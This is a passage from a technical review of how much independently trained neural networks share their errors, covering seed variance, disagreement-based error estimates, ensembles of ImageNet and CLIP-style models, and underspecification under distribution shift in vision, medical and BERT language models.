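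When copies trained with the same randomness for the first 50 of 500 epochs and different randomness after that, their final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the randomness differed from the start.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, repeated training on a much larger scale, with 60,000 runs of one small ResNet on CIFAR-10 for each of several training lengths. This many runs gives an almost exact estimate of q for each image. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the fully trained networks, and another by 60.7%.

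The fully trained networks averaged 94.42% accuracy, with a gap of 1.4 percentage points between the best and worst. To test whether some seeds produce better networks, Jordan split the test set in half. The quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other. He estimated that on unlimited new data from the same source, accuracy would vary between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.033 percentage points. The seed therefore has almost no effect on a fully trained network's accuracy on new data, although it affects which images the network gets wrong.

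Jordan also found that errors on different images are nearly independent within a run. Of the networks, 21.83% classified both of the images above correctly, and independence predicts 21.97%. This independence differs from a κ of 0. A network's failure on one image gives almost no information about whether it will fail on another, but two networks can still fail on many of the same images, because some images have a low q for every run.

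κ between two seeds can be calculated from Jordan's figures. Let q be the probability that a run misclassifies a given image. If errors on different images are independent, the variance of test accuracy between runs is the average of q(1 − q) divided by the number of test images. The standard deviation predicted from Jordan's data is 0.145 percentage points on 10,000 images, so the average of q(1 − q) is 10,000 × 0.00145², or 0.021. Exactly one of two runs is correct on an image with probability 2q(1 − q), so their error inconsistency is 0.042. The value expected by chance at the same accuracy is 2 × 0.9442 × 0.0558, or 0.105. κ is therefore 1 − 0.042/0.105, or about 0.60, and two runs share about 62% of their errors.

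The formula κ = Var(q)/(p(1 − p)) needs no extra assumption here. Two runs with separately chosen seeds are independent by design, so they can agree beyond chance only because the same images are easy or hard for the whole pipeline. The result, about 0.60, is close to the value for the twenty CIFAR-10 networks from the architecture search, which suggests that those networks differed about as much as copies of a single network trained with different seeds. The comparison is rough because the networks from the search were more accurate.

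Training length matters a great deal. When networks were trained for 4 epochs instead of 64, those that did well on one half of the test set also tended to do well on the other, which meant that some seeds had produced better networks. Jordan estimated that true accuracy varied between these runs with a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points. He found little variation in true accuracy among 1,000 fully trained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet, but much more when the test images came from a different source than the training images.

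### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Two separately trained copies of a network disagree on about as many test images as each one gets wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks and compared their error rate with the share of test images they labeled differently. For two networks with an error rate of 10%, this share could range from 0 to 20%, but in practice it was close to 10%.

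The table gives the averages for 100 ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| What differed between the networks | Error rate | Different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Data order | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal had reported the pattern in 2020 for networks trained on separate data. Jiang and colleagues expected networks trained on the same data to disagree much less, but the difference was only about five percentage points. A developer can therefore estimate a network's error rate on new, unlabeled images by training a second copy and counting how often the two disagree.

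Nakkiran and Bansal found that disagreement is more common than error on many images and less common on many others, and that these differences roughly cancel out over the test set. For example, an image that every network gives the same wrong label has an error rate of 100% and no disagreement. A simple division into easy images, which every network gets right, and hard images, on which every network guesses, does not explain the pattern, because disagreement would then equal the error rate on each image.

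Jiang and colleagues explain this balance by calibration. A group of networks is calibrated if its vote shares match the true frequencies, so that of all the images that 30% of the networks call a cat, 30% are cats. Suppose the only classes are cat and dog, and a share v of the networks call an image a cat. Two randomly chosen networks then disagree on that image with probability 2v(1 − v). If the group is calibrated, a share v of all such images are cats, on which a random network is wrong with probability 1 − v, and the rest are dogs, on which it is wrong with probability v. The error rate is therefore v(1 − v) + (1 − v)v = 2v(1 − v), the same as the disagreement rate, because the true label is distributed like the vote of one more network.

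The proof shows that calibration is sufficient, but Jiang and colleagues do not explain why networks trained from different seeds are calibrated. In their experiments, the gap between error and disagreement was larger where calibration was worse. Networks that shared training data were less well calibrated, which fits the lower disagreement in the first two rows of the table.

Jordan's results support the two-class case. When disagreement equals the error rate, the variance of test accuracy between runs should be the error rate divided by twice the number of test images. Jordan divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in 511 ways, and this formula accounted for 99.6% of the differences between the resulting tasks in how much test accuracy varied from run to run.

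With two classes, two networks give different labels exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong, so d equals 1 − p. Substituting this into the formula for κ gives

κ = 1 − (1 − p)/(2p(1 − p)) = 1 − 1/(2p).

Two networks trained from different seeds should therefore have a κ of 0.33 at 75% accuracy, 0.44 at 90% and almost 0.5 near 100%. With more than two classes κ can be higher, because two networks that give different wrong labels still count as consistent. For the networks in the table that differed only in their starting weights, κ must be at least 0.31.

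## Networks trained by different methods on different data

Meding and colleagues found a near-constant κ between networks with similar designs and training data. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, asked whether equally accurate networks still make similar errors when their training has much less in common. They could test this with CLIP and similar networks, which had learned from web images and captions but could match the accuracy of ordinary networks on ImageNet.

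### Five degrees of difference

The researchers trained or collected 82 models and compared them with one base network, a typical ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They sorted the models by whether they differed from it in random seed, settings (such as the learning rate), architecture, training objective or dataset. These differences accumulate, so a network with a new architecture usually has new settings too, and one trained on a new dataset may differ in all of these ways.

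Most of the comparisons use only the 50 models that correctly label between 74% and 78% of the ImageNet validation images. The paper reports error inconsistency, d. The κ values in the table follow from d and the two accuracies.

| What differs from the base network | Models | d | κ with the base network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 1 | 0.085 | 0.77 |
| Settings | 26 | 0.085–0.113 | 0.70–0.77 |
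| Architecture | 17 | 0.103–0.147 | 0.60–0.71 |
| Objective | 2 | 0.125–0.128 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Dataset | 4 | 0.125–0.230 | 0.37–0.65 |

The paper gives the base network's accuracy as 76.5% in some places and 76.2% in others. The table assumes 76.2%, but using 76.5% would change κ by only about 0.01. The differences in accuracy between networks are small enough that κ could still exceed 0.9 for every pair. Sampling error is also small, since with 50,000 images a confidence interval for κ is only about 0.02 wide.

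A copy of the base network trained with a new seed makes about 82% of the base network's errors. ALIGN, a Google network trained on web images and their captions, shares the fewest, at 53%. When two networks are each 76% accurate and exactly one of them is right on 20% of inputs (d = 0.20), their error consistency (κ) is about 0.45.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues conclude that errors become less correlated as training diverges. This holds for the average of each category of training difference, but individual models in different categories overlap. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with ordinary labels, has a κ of 0.60 with the base network, lower than either model with a new objective. One of the four models with a new dataset has a κ of 0.65. It was trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that the standard ImageNet photographs come from, so its data were not very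 different. Only the three networks trained on web images and captions have a clearly lower κ than the rest.

### Averaging two networks

If two networks fail on different images, combining them should correct some of the errors. The researchers tested this by averaging the scores that the two networks gave each class. When only one network is right, the more confident one usually determines the result. Suppose one network gives a photograph of a husky an 80% probability of "husky" and 20% of "wolf", and the other gives it 45% and 55%. The average favours "husky", at 62.5%. If the first network had instead given "husky" only 55% and the second had given "wolf" 80%, the average would have favoured "wolf" and the combined prediction would have been wrong.

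This works only if the networks' confidences are comparable, so the researchers first rescaled each network's scores to make its confidence match how often it was right.

A short calculation relates the gain to d. Let c be the share of split images (those that exactly one network gets right) on which the ensemble is right. If the ensemble keeps every answer on which both networks are right and gains nothing where both are wrong, its accuracy is r + cd, where r is the share of images that both get right. The average accuracy of the two networks is r + d/2. The ensemble's gain over that average is therefore

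gain = d(c − ½).

Ensembling gives no gain if the networks never split, or if the ensemble resolves the splits no better than a coin flip. The next table gives c for five of the pairs, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Second network | Its accuracy | d | Ensemble accuracy | Splits resolved correctly (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, new seed | 76.2% | 0.085 | 77.3% | 63% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.9% | 0.114 | 78.7% | 69% |
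| SimCLR | 75.6% | 0.128 | 78.4% | 69% |
| CLIP-S | 75.7% | 0.169 | 80.4% | 77% |
| ALIGN | 75.5% | 0.230 | 83.4% | 83% |

ResNet-50 and ALIGN, whose accuracies the paper reports as 76.5% and 75.5%, reach 83.4% as an ensemble. Pairing ResNet-50 with a copy trained from a new seed adds only about one point. Less than half of this difference arises because ResNet-50 and ALIGN split more often, meaning that only one of them is right. If their ensemble had resolved only 63% of these splits correctly, it would have gained about 3 points over the average of its members, not 7.5. The rest of the difference arises because each network tends to be more confident than the other on the images that only it classifies correctly.

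The ensemble's accuracy alone also limits how similar the errors can be. Since c cannot exceed 1, a gain of 7.5 points requires d to be at least 0.15, so κ can be at most about 0.59 at these accuracies. Two ResNet-50s with different seeds are both wrong on about 19.5% of the images, so choosing perfectly between their answers would give an accuracy of only about 80.5%.

The limit is slightly too strict because averaging can produce the right answer when both networks are wrong, for example if both ranked the right label second. The ensemble with CLIP-S was right on 355 images that both networks got wrong, less than 1% of the validation set. The check also uses the same images and models as d, so it confirms the measurement but does not repeat it on new data.

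### Man-made objects and nature

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared the networks' confidence image by image to find where they differ. Two ResNet-50s with different seeds were about equally confident on the images that only one of them got right. ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B3 each tended to be more confident than the other on the images that only it got right, but these images were not concentrated in particular classes. The difference in confidence between ResNet-50 and CLIP-S was larger and depended on the subject of the photograph, with CLIP-S doing better on man-made objects and ResNet-50 on animals and other natural subjects.

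The researchers suspect CLIP's training data are the reason, because its makers collected them independently of ImageNet and in a very different way. A comparison of CLIP-S with SimCLR supports this. SimCLR learned from ImageNet's photographs with a contrastive objective, which trains a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. It also did relatively better on nature than CLIP-S did. CLIP's objective is contrastive too, but it matches images with captions, while SimCLR matches altered copies of the same image. The two networks also differ in architecture, so the comparison is only suggestive.

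The division into man-made and natural subjects is a useful description but barely improves the ensemble. When the researchers gave ResNet-50 more weight on nature classes and CLIP-S more weight on man-made ones, accuracy rose from 80.42% to 80.45%, which is fewer than 15 additional correct images. The networks' confidence on each image apparently already contained most of this information.

Adding a much less accurate network to an ensemble can still raise its accuracy. CLIP-S, which was not trained on ImageNet labels, is right on only 63.3% of the images, but adding it to ResNet-50 raises accuracy to about 78%. Its accuracy and its d of 0.27 imply that CLIP-S is right and ResNet-50 wrong on about 7% of all images. BiT-1k is 82.9% accurate alone, and combining it with networks that were all below 78% gave 86.7%. Among the ImageNet classifiers described earlier, by contrast, weaker models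 were rarely right on images that stronger ones got wrong.

*Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* (Roth, Thede and colleagues, 2023) compared 466 pairs drawn from 301 ImageNet models. Even when one model was up to 20 percentage points less accurate, it was right and the better one wrong on about 2% of images. This is weak evidence that different training had an effect, because two ResNet-50s that differ only in seed are each right where the other is wrong on about 4% of images. The paper also found that these images were concentrated in a few classes, often with related meanings. That is stronger evidence, because different seeds alone would probably not produce such groups.

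### Joined features

A network's last layer computes the network's answer from a list of numbers called features, which the earlier layers extract from the image. Two networks may disagree because they extract different features or because they use similar features differently. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested the first possibility by combining features from ResNet-50 with features from another network and training a new final layer on the combined list.

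Combining two networks' features could raise accuracy simply by providing more features. To control for this, the researchers took only part of each network's features, such as a random 25% from ResNet-50 and 75% from CLIP-S, and kept the total no larger than the number in ResNet-50 alone. The combined features still gave higher accuracy than the complete set from either network. The gain was largest for ResNet-50 and CLIP-S and smaller for pairs with more similar training. Each network's features therefore contained some useful information that the other's lacked.

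In a second test, they joined the networks' complete feature lists and selected the most dissimilar features first. Reaching 76% accuracy took an average of 2,304 features when the networks had different seeds, 2,057 when they had different settings, 1,392 when they had different architectures and 512 when they had different datasets.

Pairing networks also helped on Pascal VOC, a test with 20 classes in which one photograph may show several objects. The best pair scored 91.4% on the test's standard measure, while the best single network scored 90.7%. None of the best pairs included the network with the highest ImageNet accuracy.

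The Pascal VOC result alone does not establish that different training methods are necessary. *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* (2022) joined features from networks that differed only in their random seeds. This improved results only a little on the training task but substantially on new tasks. The ImageNet result is better evidence because the gain there grew as the training methods diverged.

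Combining more networks does not always help. *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders* (2025) examined language models that receive features from several vision networks. It found much redundancy among the vision networks, especially when there were more than two, and found that one network usually dominated a given kind of task.

### Separating objective from data

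ALIGN and CLIP differ from ResNet-50 in both objective and data, so either difference could explain their low κ values. They can also classify images zero-shot, without labelled ImageNet photographs, by comparing each image with a short phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a husky", and choosing the best match. Alternatively, researchers can train a final layer on ImageNet's labels, as they did for CLIP-S in the ensemble table. ALIGN's result in that table was zero-shot.

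The paper's appendix allows a rough separation of these causes. The next table includes three models that are too accurate for the main comparison.

| Network | Training data | Objective | Final answer | Accuracy | κ with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | ImageNet | Contrastive | ImageNet labels | 75.6% | 0.65 |
| BiT-1k | JFT, a large labelled collection | Ordinary labels | ImageNet labels | 82.9% | 0.51 |
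| CLIP-S | Web images and captions | Contrastive | ImageNet labels | 75.7% | 0.54 |
| CLIP-L | Web images and captions | Contrastive | ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 0.48 |
| ALIGN | Web images and captions | Contrastive | ImageNet labels | 84.7% | 0.47 |
| CLIP-L | Web images and captions | Contrastive | Zero-shot | 76.6% | 0.41 |
| ALIGN | Web images and captions | Contrastive | Zero-shot | 75.5% | 0.37 |

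SimCLR was trained on the same photographs with a new objective, and its κ of 0.65 is within the range for new architectures. BiT-1k was trained with the same kind of objective as ResNet-50, but on much more data from another source, and its κ is almost as low as those of CLIP-L and ALIGN with trained final layers. Some of this drop is due to BiT-1k's higher accuracy, which limits its κ to 0.80. Even so, changing the data appears to have mattered more than changing the objective, but there are only one or two networks of each kind, and they also differ in size and architecture.

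The κ values understate the effect of zero-shot classification. With a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels, ALIGN is more accurate than ResNet-50, which limits their κ to 0.73, and the measured κ is 64% of that limit. For zero-shot ALIGN, the limit is 0.98 and the measured κ is only 38% of it. Much of the disagreement between zero-shot ALIGN and ResNet-50 may therefore be about how to apply ImageNet's labels, which ResNet-50 learned from more than a million examples. The κ of 0.54 between CLIP-S and ResNet-50 is probably the best single estimate of the effect of different training, because CLIP-S has a final layer trained on the same labels and its accuracy is close to ResNet-50's.

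Later work confirms that the final step can change which images a network gets wrong. In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) tested SigLIP 2, a successor to CLIP, with different phrases for the same classes. The best single phrase gave 84.5% accuracy on the ImageNet validation images. Using the correct answers to choose the best of eight phrases for each image would give 92.0%. Some of this gain is luck from having eight attempts, but the network was the same every time.

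For the class "polecat", the phrase "a origami polecat" gave the correct answer on 84% of the images and the next best phrase on 52%, although none of the photographs show origami. Only 32% of the images in that class have a correct label. Some zero-shot errors on ImageNet may therefore be due more to labels and wording than to vision.

Evidence from controlled training is more mixed on the effects of objective and data. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's good results on shifted data. The main cause was the diversity of the training images, while the captions and the contrastive objective contributed little or nothing. But the study measured accuracy, and two networks with the same drop in accuracy can misclassify different images.

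Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained two vision transformers of the same design on the same 10 million web images. One used CLIP's objective with captions, and the other used DINO, which learns from images alone. With final layers trained on ImageNet, CLIP reached 65.8% accuracy and DINO 66.4%. On Stanford Cars, which requires telling car models apart, CLIP scored 74.7% and DINO 54.1%. On Flowers, CLIP scored 78.7% and DINO 80.7%. The objective can therefore give networks with matched ImageNet accuracy quite different abilities, even when they see the same images. However, captions are also data, and one that names a car model gives CLIP information that DINO never receives. Liu and colleagues did not measure κ, so their experiment does not show how far the two networks' ImageNet errors overlapped.

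### Why κ stayed almost constant before

The κ of about 0.7 that Meding and colleagues found fits these measurements. They mostly changed seeds, settings and convolutional architectures, and those changes give κ values between about 0.64 and 0.77 here too. Their two halves of ImageNet came from the same source and had the same kind of labels, so none of these changes is comparable to learning from web captions.

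The new seed provides the baseline that was missing from the earlier comparison of very different models. Chance elements of training alone keep κ at 0.77, so only values below that indicate an effect of the method. A simple model can remove the effect of chance. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that copies of two training pipelines get a given image right. For equal accuracies p, κ between the pipelines is the covariance of q₁ and q₂ over the images, divided by p(1 − p). The correlation between q₁ and q₂ is then

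κ between the pipelines / √(κ within the first × κ within the second),

where "within" means between copies that differ only in seed. If κ within every pipeline is 0.77, the correlation is at least 0.91 for new settings and between 0.78 and 0.92 for new architectures. It is 0.70 for CLIP-S and about 0.5 for zero-shot ALIGN. New settings thus hardly change which images are hard, while very different training changes it considerably. The figures for CLIP-S and ALIGN are rough, because the paper does not report copies of either with other seeds.

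Even for zero-shot ALIGN, κ remains well above 0, as expected if some images are hard for both networks. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that a claim of excessive agreement depends on the baseline and on the models and test items chosen. Here, a κ of 0.37 is high compared with independent errors but low compared with two copies of ResNet-50.

### Newer networks trained on web data

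*UniQuery* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) removes the difference in final layers by training all its networks further on the same task, recognising attributes of pedestrians such as hats or backpacks. It tested the networks on two collections of photographs not used in training. Two copies of the same network shared 89–93% of their errors. CLIP and DINOv3, a recent version of DINO, shared 72% on one collection and 77% on the other. Their original training still influenced their errors after both had learned the same task from the same images.

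These percentages are not corrected for chance, so they cannot be compared directly with those for ImageNet. The contrast with copies of one network is still informative, and the ensemble results are consistent with it. Adding a second copy raised the average score by at most 0.10 points, while adding a different network raised it by 0.4 to 0.6 points. Nearly all of the gain over DINOv3 alone came from one of the two collections.

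Nguyen and colleagues also paired DINOv3 with each of twelve networks trained on web images and text, including CLIP. Each of the twelve shared between 66% and 72% of its errors with DINOv3. Because the overlap varied so little, the best pair was largely determined by the second network's accuracy. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that when a second network's features were joined with CLIP's, the second network helped most if its own visual features were strong.

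Different origins have a weaker effect on models that answer questions about pictures. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 such models from eight families on about 20,000 questions. The average correlation between two models' scores was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Models in a family share much of their data, architecture and training method, so the comparison does not separate the effects of these factors. The correlations also partly reflect the questions themselves, since all 17 models answered 41.6% of them correctly.

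A vote weighted by each model's accuracy was right on 86.7% of the questions, only 0.4 points more than the best single model. Choosing the best of the 17 answers to each question would have given 95.1%, so the vote made little use of the helpful disagreement between models. Five of the 17 models belonged to one family, and on 2.5% of the questions the majority outvoted a correct answer from the best model. When Bugaud combined the answers within each family and then took a vote between families, the ensemble recovered 26% of the score on those questions, but lost 1.5 points on the much larger group where the majority and the best model had both been right.

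## Retrained models when the data change

Copies of a network that differ only in random seed usually have matched accuracy on ordinary test data and share most of their errors, but they can behave very differently on data from another source. In one experiment, 100 copies of a language model all scored about 84% on the usual test, but their accuracy on one simple kind of sentence pair ranged from 0% to 66%.

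*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) attributes such results to underspecification. A training pipeline is underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well in-distribution, even with the same data and architecture. If the pipeline checks only in-distribution accuracy, arbitrary choices such as the seed determine which of these models it returns. This matters when the models rely on different features of the input.

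### Two equally good cues

Suppose a network has to sort photographs into two equally common classes, cows and camels. In the training data, the animal's shape indicates the right class 95% of the time, and so does the background. The two cues fail independently. Model A uses only the shape and model B only the background. Model C uses both and guesses when they conflict. Both cues are right on 90.25% of the photographs and they conflict on 9.5%, so model C is also right 95% of the time.

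Now the photographs come from a zoo, where the background has nothing to do with the animal and is right only half the time.

| Model | Cue | Accuracy on the training source | Accuracy at the zoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shape | 95% | 95% |
| B | Background | 95% | 50% |
| C | Both | 95% | 72.5% |

These differences cannot be detected from accuracy on the training source, but they may be detectable from κ. A and B have a κ of 0 even before the shift because the cues fail on different photographs. If the cues failed on the same photographs, A and B would make identical errors on the training source (κ = 1) but would still differ at the zoo.

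A small change to the example produces what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. If the background is right 99% of the time in training and the shape is still right 95% of the time, the most accurate model has to follow the background whenever the two conflict. Every well-trained copy will then drop to 50% at the zoo. The paper's real example is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around the spots they judged cancerous. The ink helped predict the diagnosis in the training photographs, but it would be missing from photographs of patients no doctor had examined yet.

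When a failure is structural, retraining with another seed does not help, and a model with the desired behaviour will score lower on the original test. In an underspecified pipeline, at least one of the equally accurate models may already behave as desired. The developer then needs another criterion to find it, but does not have to give up accuracy.

Models much simpler than neural networks can also be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic with a standard model that has two unknowns: the transmission rate, β, and the average number of days people stay infectious, D. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. For example, a β of 0.2 with a D of 10 days and a β of 0.6 with a D of 2 days both give growth of 10% a day. But the first epidemic would peak with about 15% of the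 population infected at once, and the second with about 1.5%. In the simulations, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start.

A similar ambiguity arises in genetics. Researchers who build a score to predict a trait from a person's genes have to choose among variants that nearly always occur together, and in the original population the choice hardly matters. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for the pressure inside the eye, each using a different choice of variants. The scores were about equally accurate for British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, but their accuracy varied much more for non-British participants. The rank correlation between the scores' accuracy for British participants and their accuracy for non-British participants was only 0.135.

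### How to test for underspecification

For neural networks, the researchers train the same pipeline many times, usually changing only the random seed. They confirm that the copies have nearly the same in-distribution accuracy, then run one or more stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test does not. If the results of a stress test vary widely between copies, the training pipeline leaves that behaviour unspecified. If all the copies do equally badly, a structural failure is more likely.

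The paper describes three kinds of stress test.

| Kind | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Divide an ordinary test set into groups and compare the accuracies | Photographs of skin, grouped by skin type |
| Shifted | Measure accuracy on data that differ from the training data in a specific way | Photographs of retinas from a new type of camera |
| Contrastive | Change one part of an input and compare the outputs | Sentences with "a man" replaced by "a woman" |

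D'Amour and colleagues then compare the amount of variation on the stress test with the amount on the ordinary test. They also check whether the copies that did slightly better on the ordinary test did better on the stress test too, which would mean the copies were not really equal to begin with. Finally, they check whether the variation reflects lasting differences between the copies or only chance.

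Test accuracy can vary a good deal between retrained models by chance, because any test set is finite. Jordan measured how much with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. He fine-tuned (further trained) two sizes of BERT, in 1,000 separate runs each, to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard deviation of test accuracy between runs was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Jordan estimated that it would be 0.21 and 2.08 points on unlimited new data from the same source. Nearly all the variation between copies of the smaller model was therefore noise from the finite test set, while copies of the larger model differed in quality even without a distribution shift.

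### Image recognition

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already been trained on 300 million other images. They stress-tested the copies on ImageNet-C, which contains distorted versions of the ImageNet validation images, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The next table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. All distortions are at their greatest strength.

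| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The standard deviation of accuracy across copies of ResNet-50 is more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. With 50 copies, this implies that the best and worst were probably about 11 percentage points apart on pixelated images. Accuracy on ordinary images did not predict which copies would do well on distorted ones, and a copy that did well on one distortion did not reliably do well on another.

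The differences in accuracy on ObjectNet are small but seem to be real. A permutation test, which shuffles errors among the copies to see how much variation chance would produce, gave p-values of 0.002 for ResNet-50 and below 0.001 for BiT. On ordinary ImageNet images the p-values were 0.20 and 0.47, so the small differences there could easily be due to chance.

The paper also reports how often two copies gave an image different labels. For ResNet-50, this rose from 16.0% of images on ImageNet to 50.9% on ObjectNet, and for BiT it rose from 6.4% to 25.3%. D'Amour and colleagues treat the increase as further evidence of underspecification. However, the copies also made many more errors on ObjectNet, and networks that make more errors usually disagree more. Relative to the error rate, disagreement rose only from 66% to 69% for ResNet-50 and from 46% to 53% for BiT, so most of the extra disagreement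 seems to come from the images being harder.

These shares also give lower limits for κ, because they include images that both copies get wrong in different ways, which κ counts as agreement. For two copies of BiT, κ is at least 0.73 on ImageNet and at least 0.49 on ObjectNet, so they still fail on many of the same ObjectNet images. For ResNet-50, disagreement on ObjectNet is too high to give a useful limit.

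### Medical images and health records

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model usually gets one trained copy, so differences between copies matter more in hospitals than in research on ImageNet. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' performance varied more on 287 photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data than on the ordinary test set of 3,712 photographs. The smaller number of photographs did not seem to explain the greater variation (p = 0.007).

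Two of these copies also clearly differed on the new camera in how well their predicted probabilities of disease matched the actual frequencies, though the match was almost the same on each of the four familiar cameras. A doctor who chose a threshold for referring patients could therefore get different results from two copies that had seemed interchangeable.

The evidence is weaker for a network that recognises skin conditions. Across ten copies of the network, accuracy varied more on some skin types than it did overall. The researchers shuffled the skin types among the photographs to test whether the small size of the groups could explain this. The p-values for the four skin types were 0.54, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.03. Four independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower by chance about 11% of the time.

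The health records study provides more direct evidence about single decisions. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 copies of a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours, using the records of about 700,000 patients. Five copies used each of three types of recurrent unit, so not all of the variation is due to the seed. On the ordinary test, the copies scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a 100-point measure of how well they identify patients at risk.

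The copies could rely on the patient's physical condition or on the hospital's routine. For example, most patients have their blood tested in the morning, but doctors order extra tests at other times for patients they are worried about. To measure how much the copies relied on routine, the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed the results of blood tests not needed to diagnose kidney injury. Performance fell and varied more between copies.

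They then looked at individual predictions from two copies that differed only in seed. Changing the records reversed many decisions about whether a patient was at risk, and most reversals affected different patients or different times in the two copies. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without any times did just as well on the ordinary test. Models trained with times could therefore have ignored this part of the hospital's routine without losing accuracy. However, the time of day may also carry some medical information, because kidney function varies over the day.

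### One hundred copies of BERT

The largest differences come from a test of grammar. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The model labels each pair according to whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small final layer that outputs the answer.

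On 9,815 new MNLI pairs, the copies were between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate. All 100 were right on 6,526 pairs and all 100 were wrong on 526. On average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the pairs, so their κ was at least 0.74 and they shared at least 78% of their errors. This is high agreement by the standards of the image networks.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This usually works on MNLI, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows the copies' accuracy on five kinds of pair for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer and guessing would score 50%.

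| What the first sentence contains | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same words with subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| A phrase such as "by the manager" after the subject | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| A relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| A passive verb | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Across all five kinds, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The worst and best copies must therefore have given different answers on at least half of these pairs, although two copies differed on only about 7% of the MNLI pairs. So high error consistency on ordinary data does not guarantee similar behaviour elsewhere. The shortcut and the grammar probably give different answers on too few MNLI pairs to affect κ much.

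The errors on passive sentences look more like a structural failure, since every copy got nearly all of those sentences wrong. Underspecification and structural failure can evidently occur in the same model, on closely related sentences.

All the pairs of one kind have the same structure, so a copy that handles that structure correctly is likely to be right on most of them. A difference in one rule can therefore change hundreds of answers, so the wide ranges do not necessarily mean that the copies differed greatly in how well they handled grammar overall.

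McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many solutions that fit the training data equally well, and that small random differences determine which one a copy reaches. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the copies that did well on the word-overlap pairs and those that did badly lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. The loss landscape gives the training error for every setting of the weights, and a basin is a region of low error. Paths of low error connect the copies within a basin, but a path from one basin to the other has to pass through settings with higher error.

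Since all 100 copies shared their pretrained weights, McCoy and colleagues expected more variation if pretraining were also repeated. D'Amour and colleagues tested this by pretraining a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuning each result 20 times. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, while accuracy on HANS again varied widely. Part of the variation depended on which pretrained model a copy came from, so fine-tuning does not erase the effects of the pretraining seed.

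The rank correlation between accuracy on MNLI and on HANS was 0.07, so choosing a copy for HANS by its MNLI score would be little better than choosing at random. The correlation with MNLI accuracy was higher, at 0.40 to 0.43, for a stress test that added spelling mistakes to MNLI sentences. A stress test that closely resembles the original task may provide less information beyond the ordinary score.

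### Stereotypes

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned the same five pretrained models for two other tasks, again with 20 copies of each. In one, the model rates how similar two sentences are. The researchers tested, for example, whether it rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". They repeated this for many professions and correlated each copy's ratings with the share of women in those jobs.

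The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all the copies did about equally well on the ordinary task. In the other task, deciding which person a pronoun refers to, ordinary accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with the share of women ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found correlations from 0.31 to 0.55 across quite different types of model. The seed can thus affect a model's reliance on stereotypes about as much as the choice of model.

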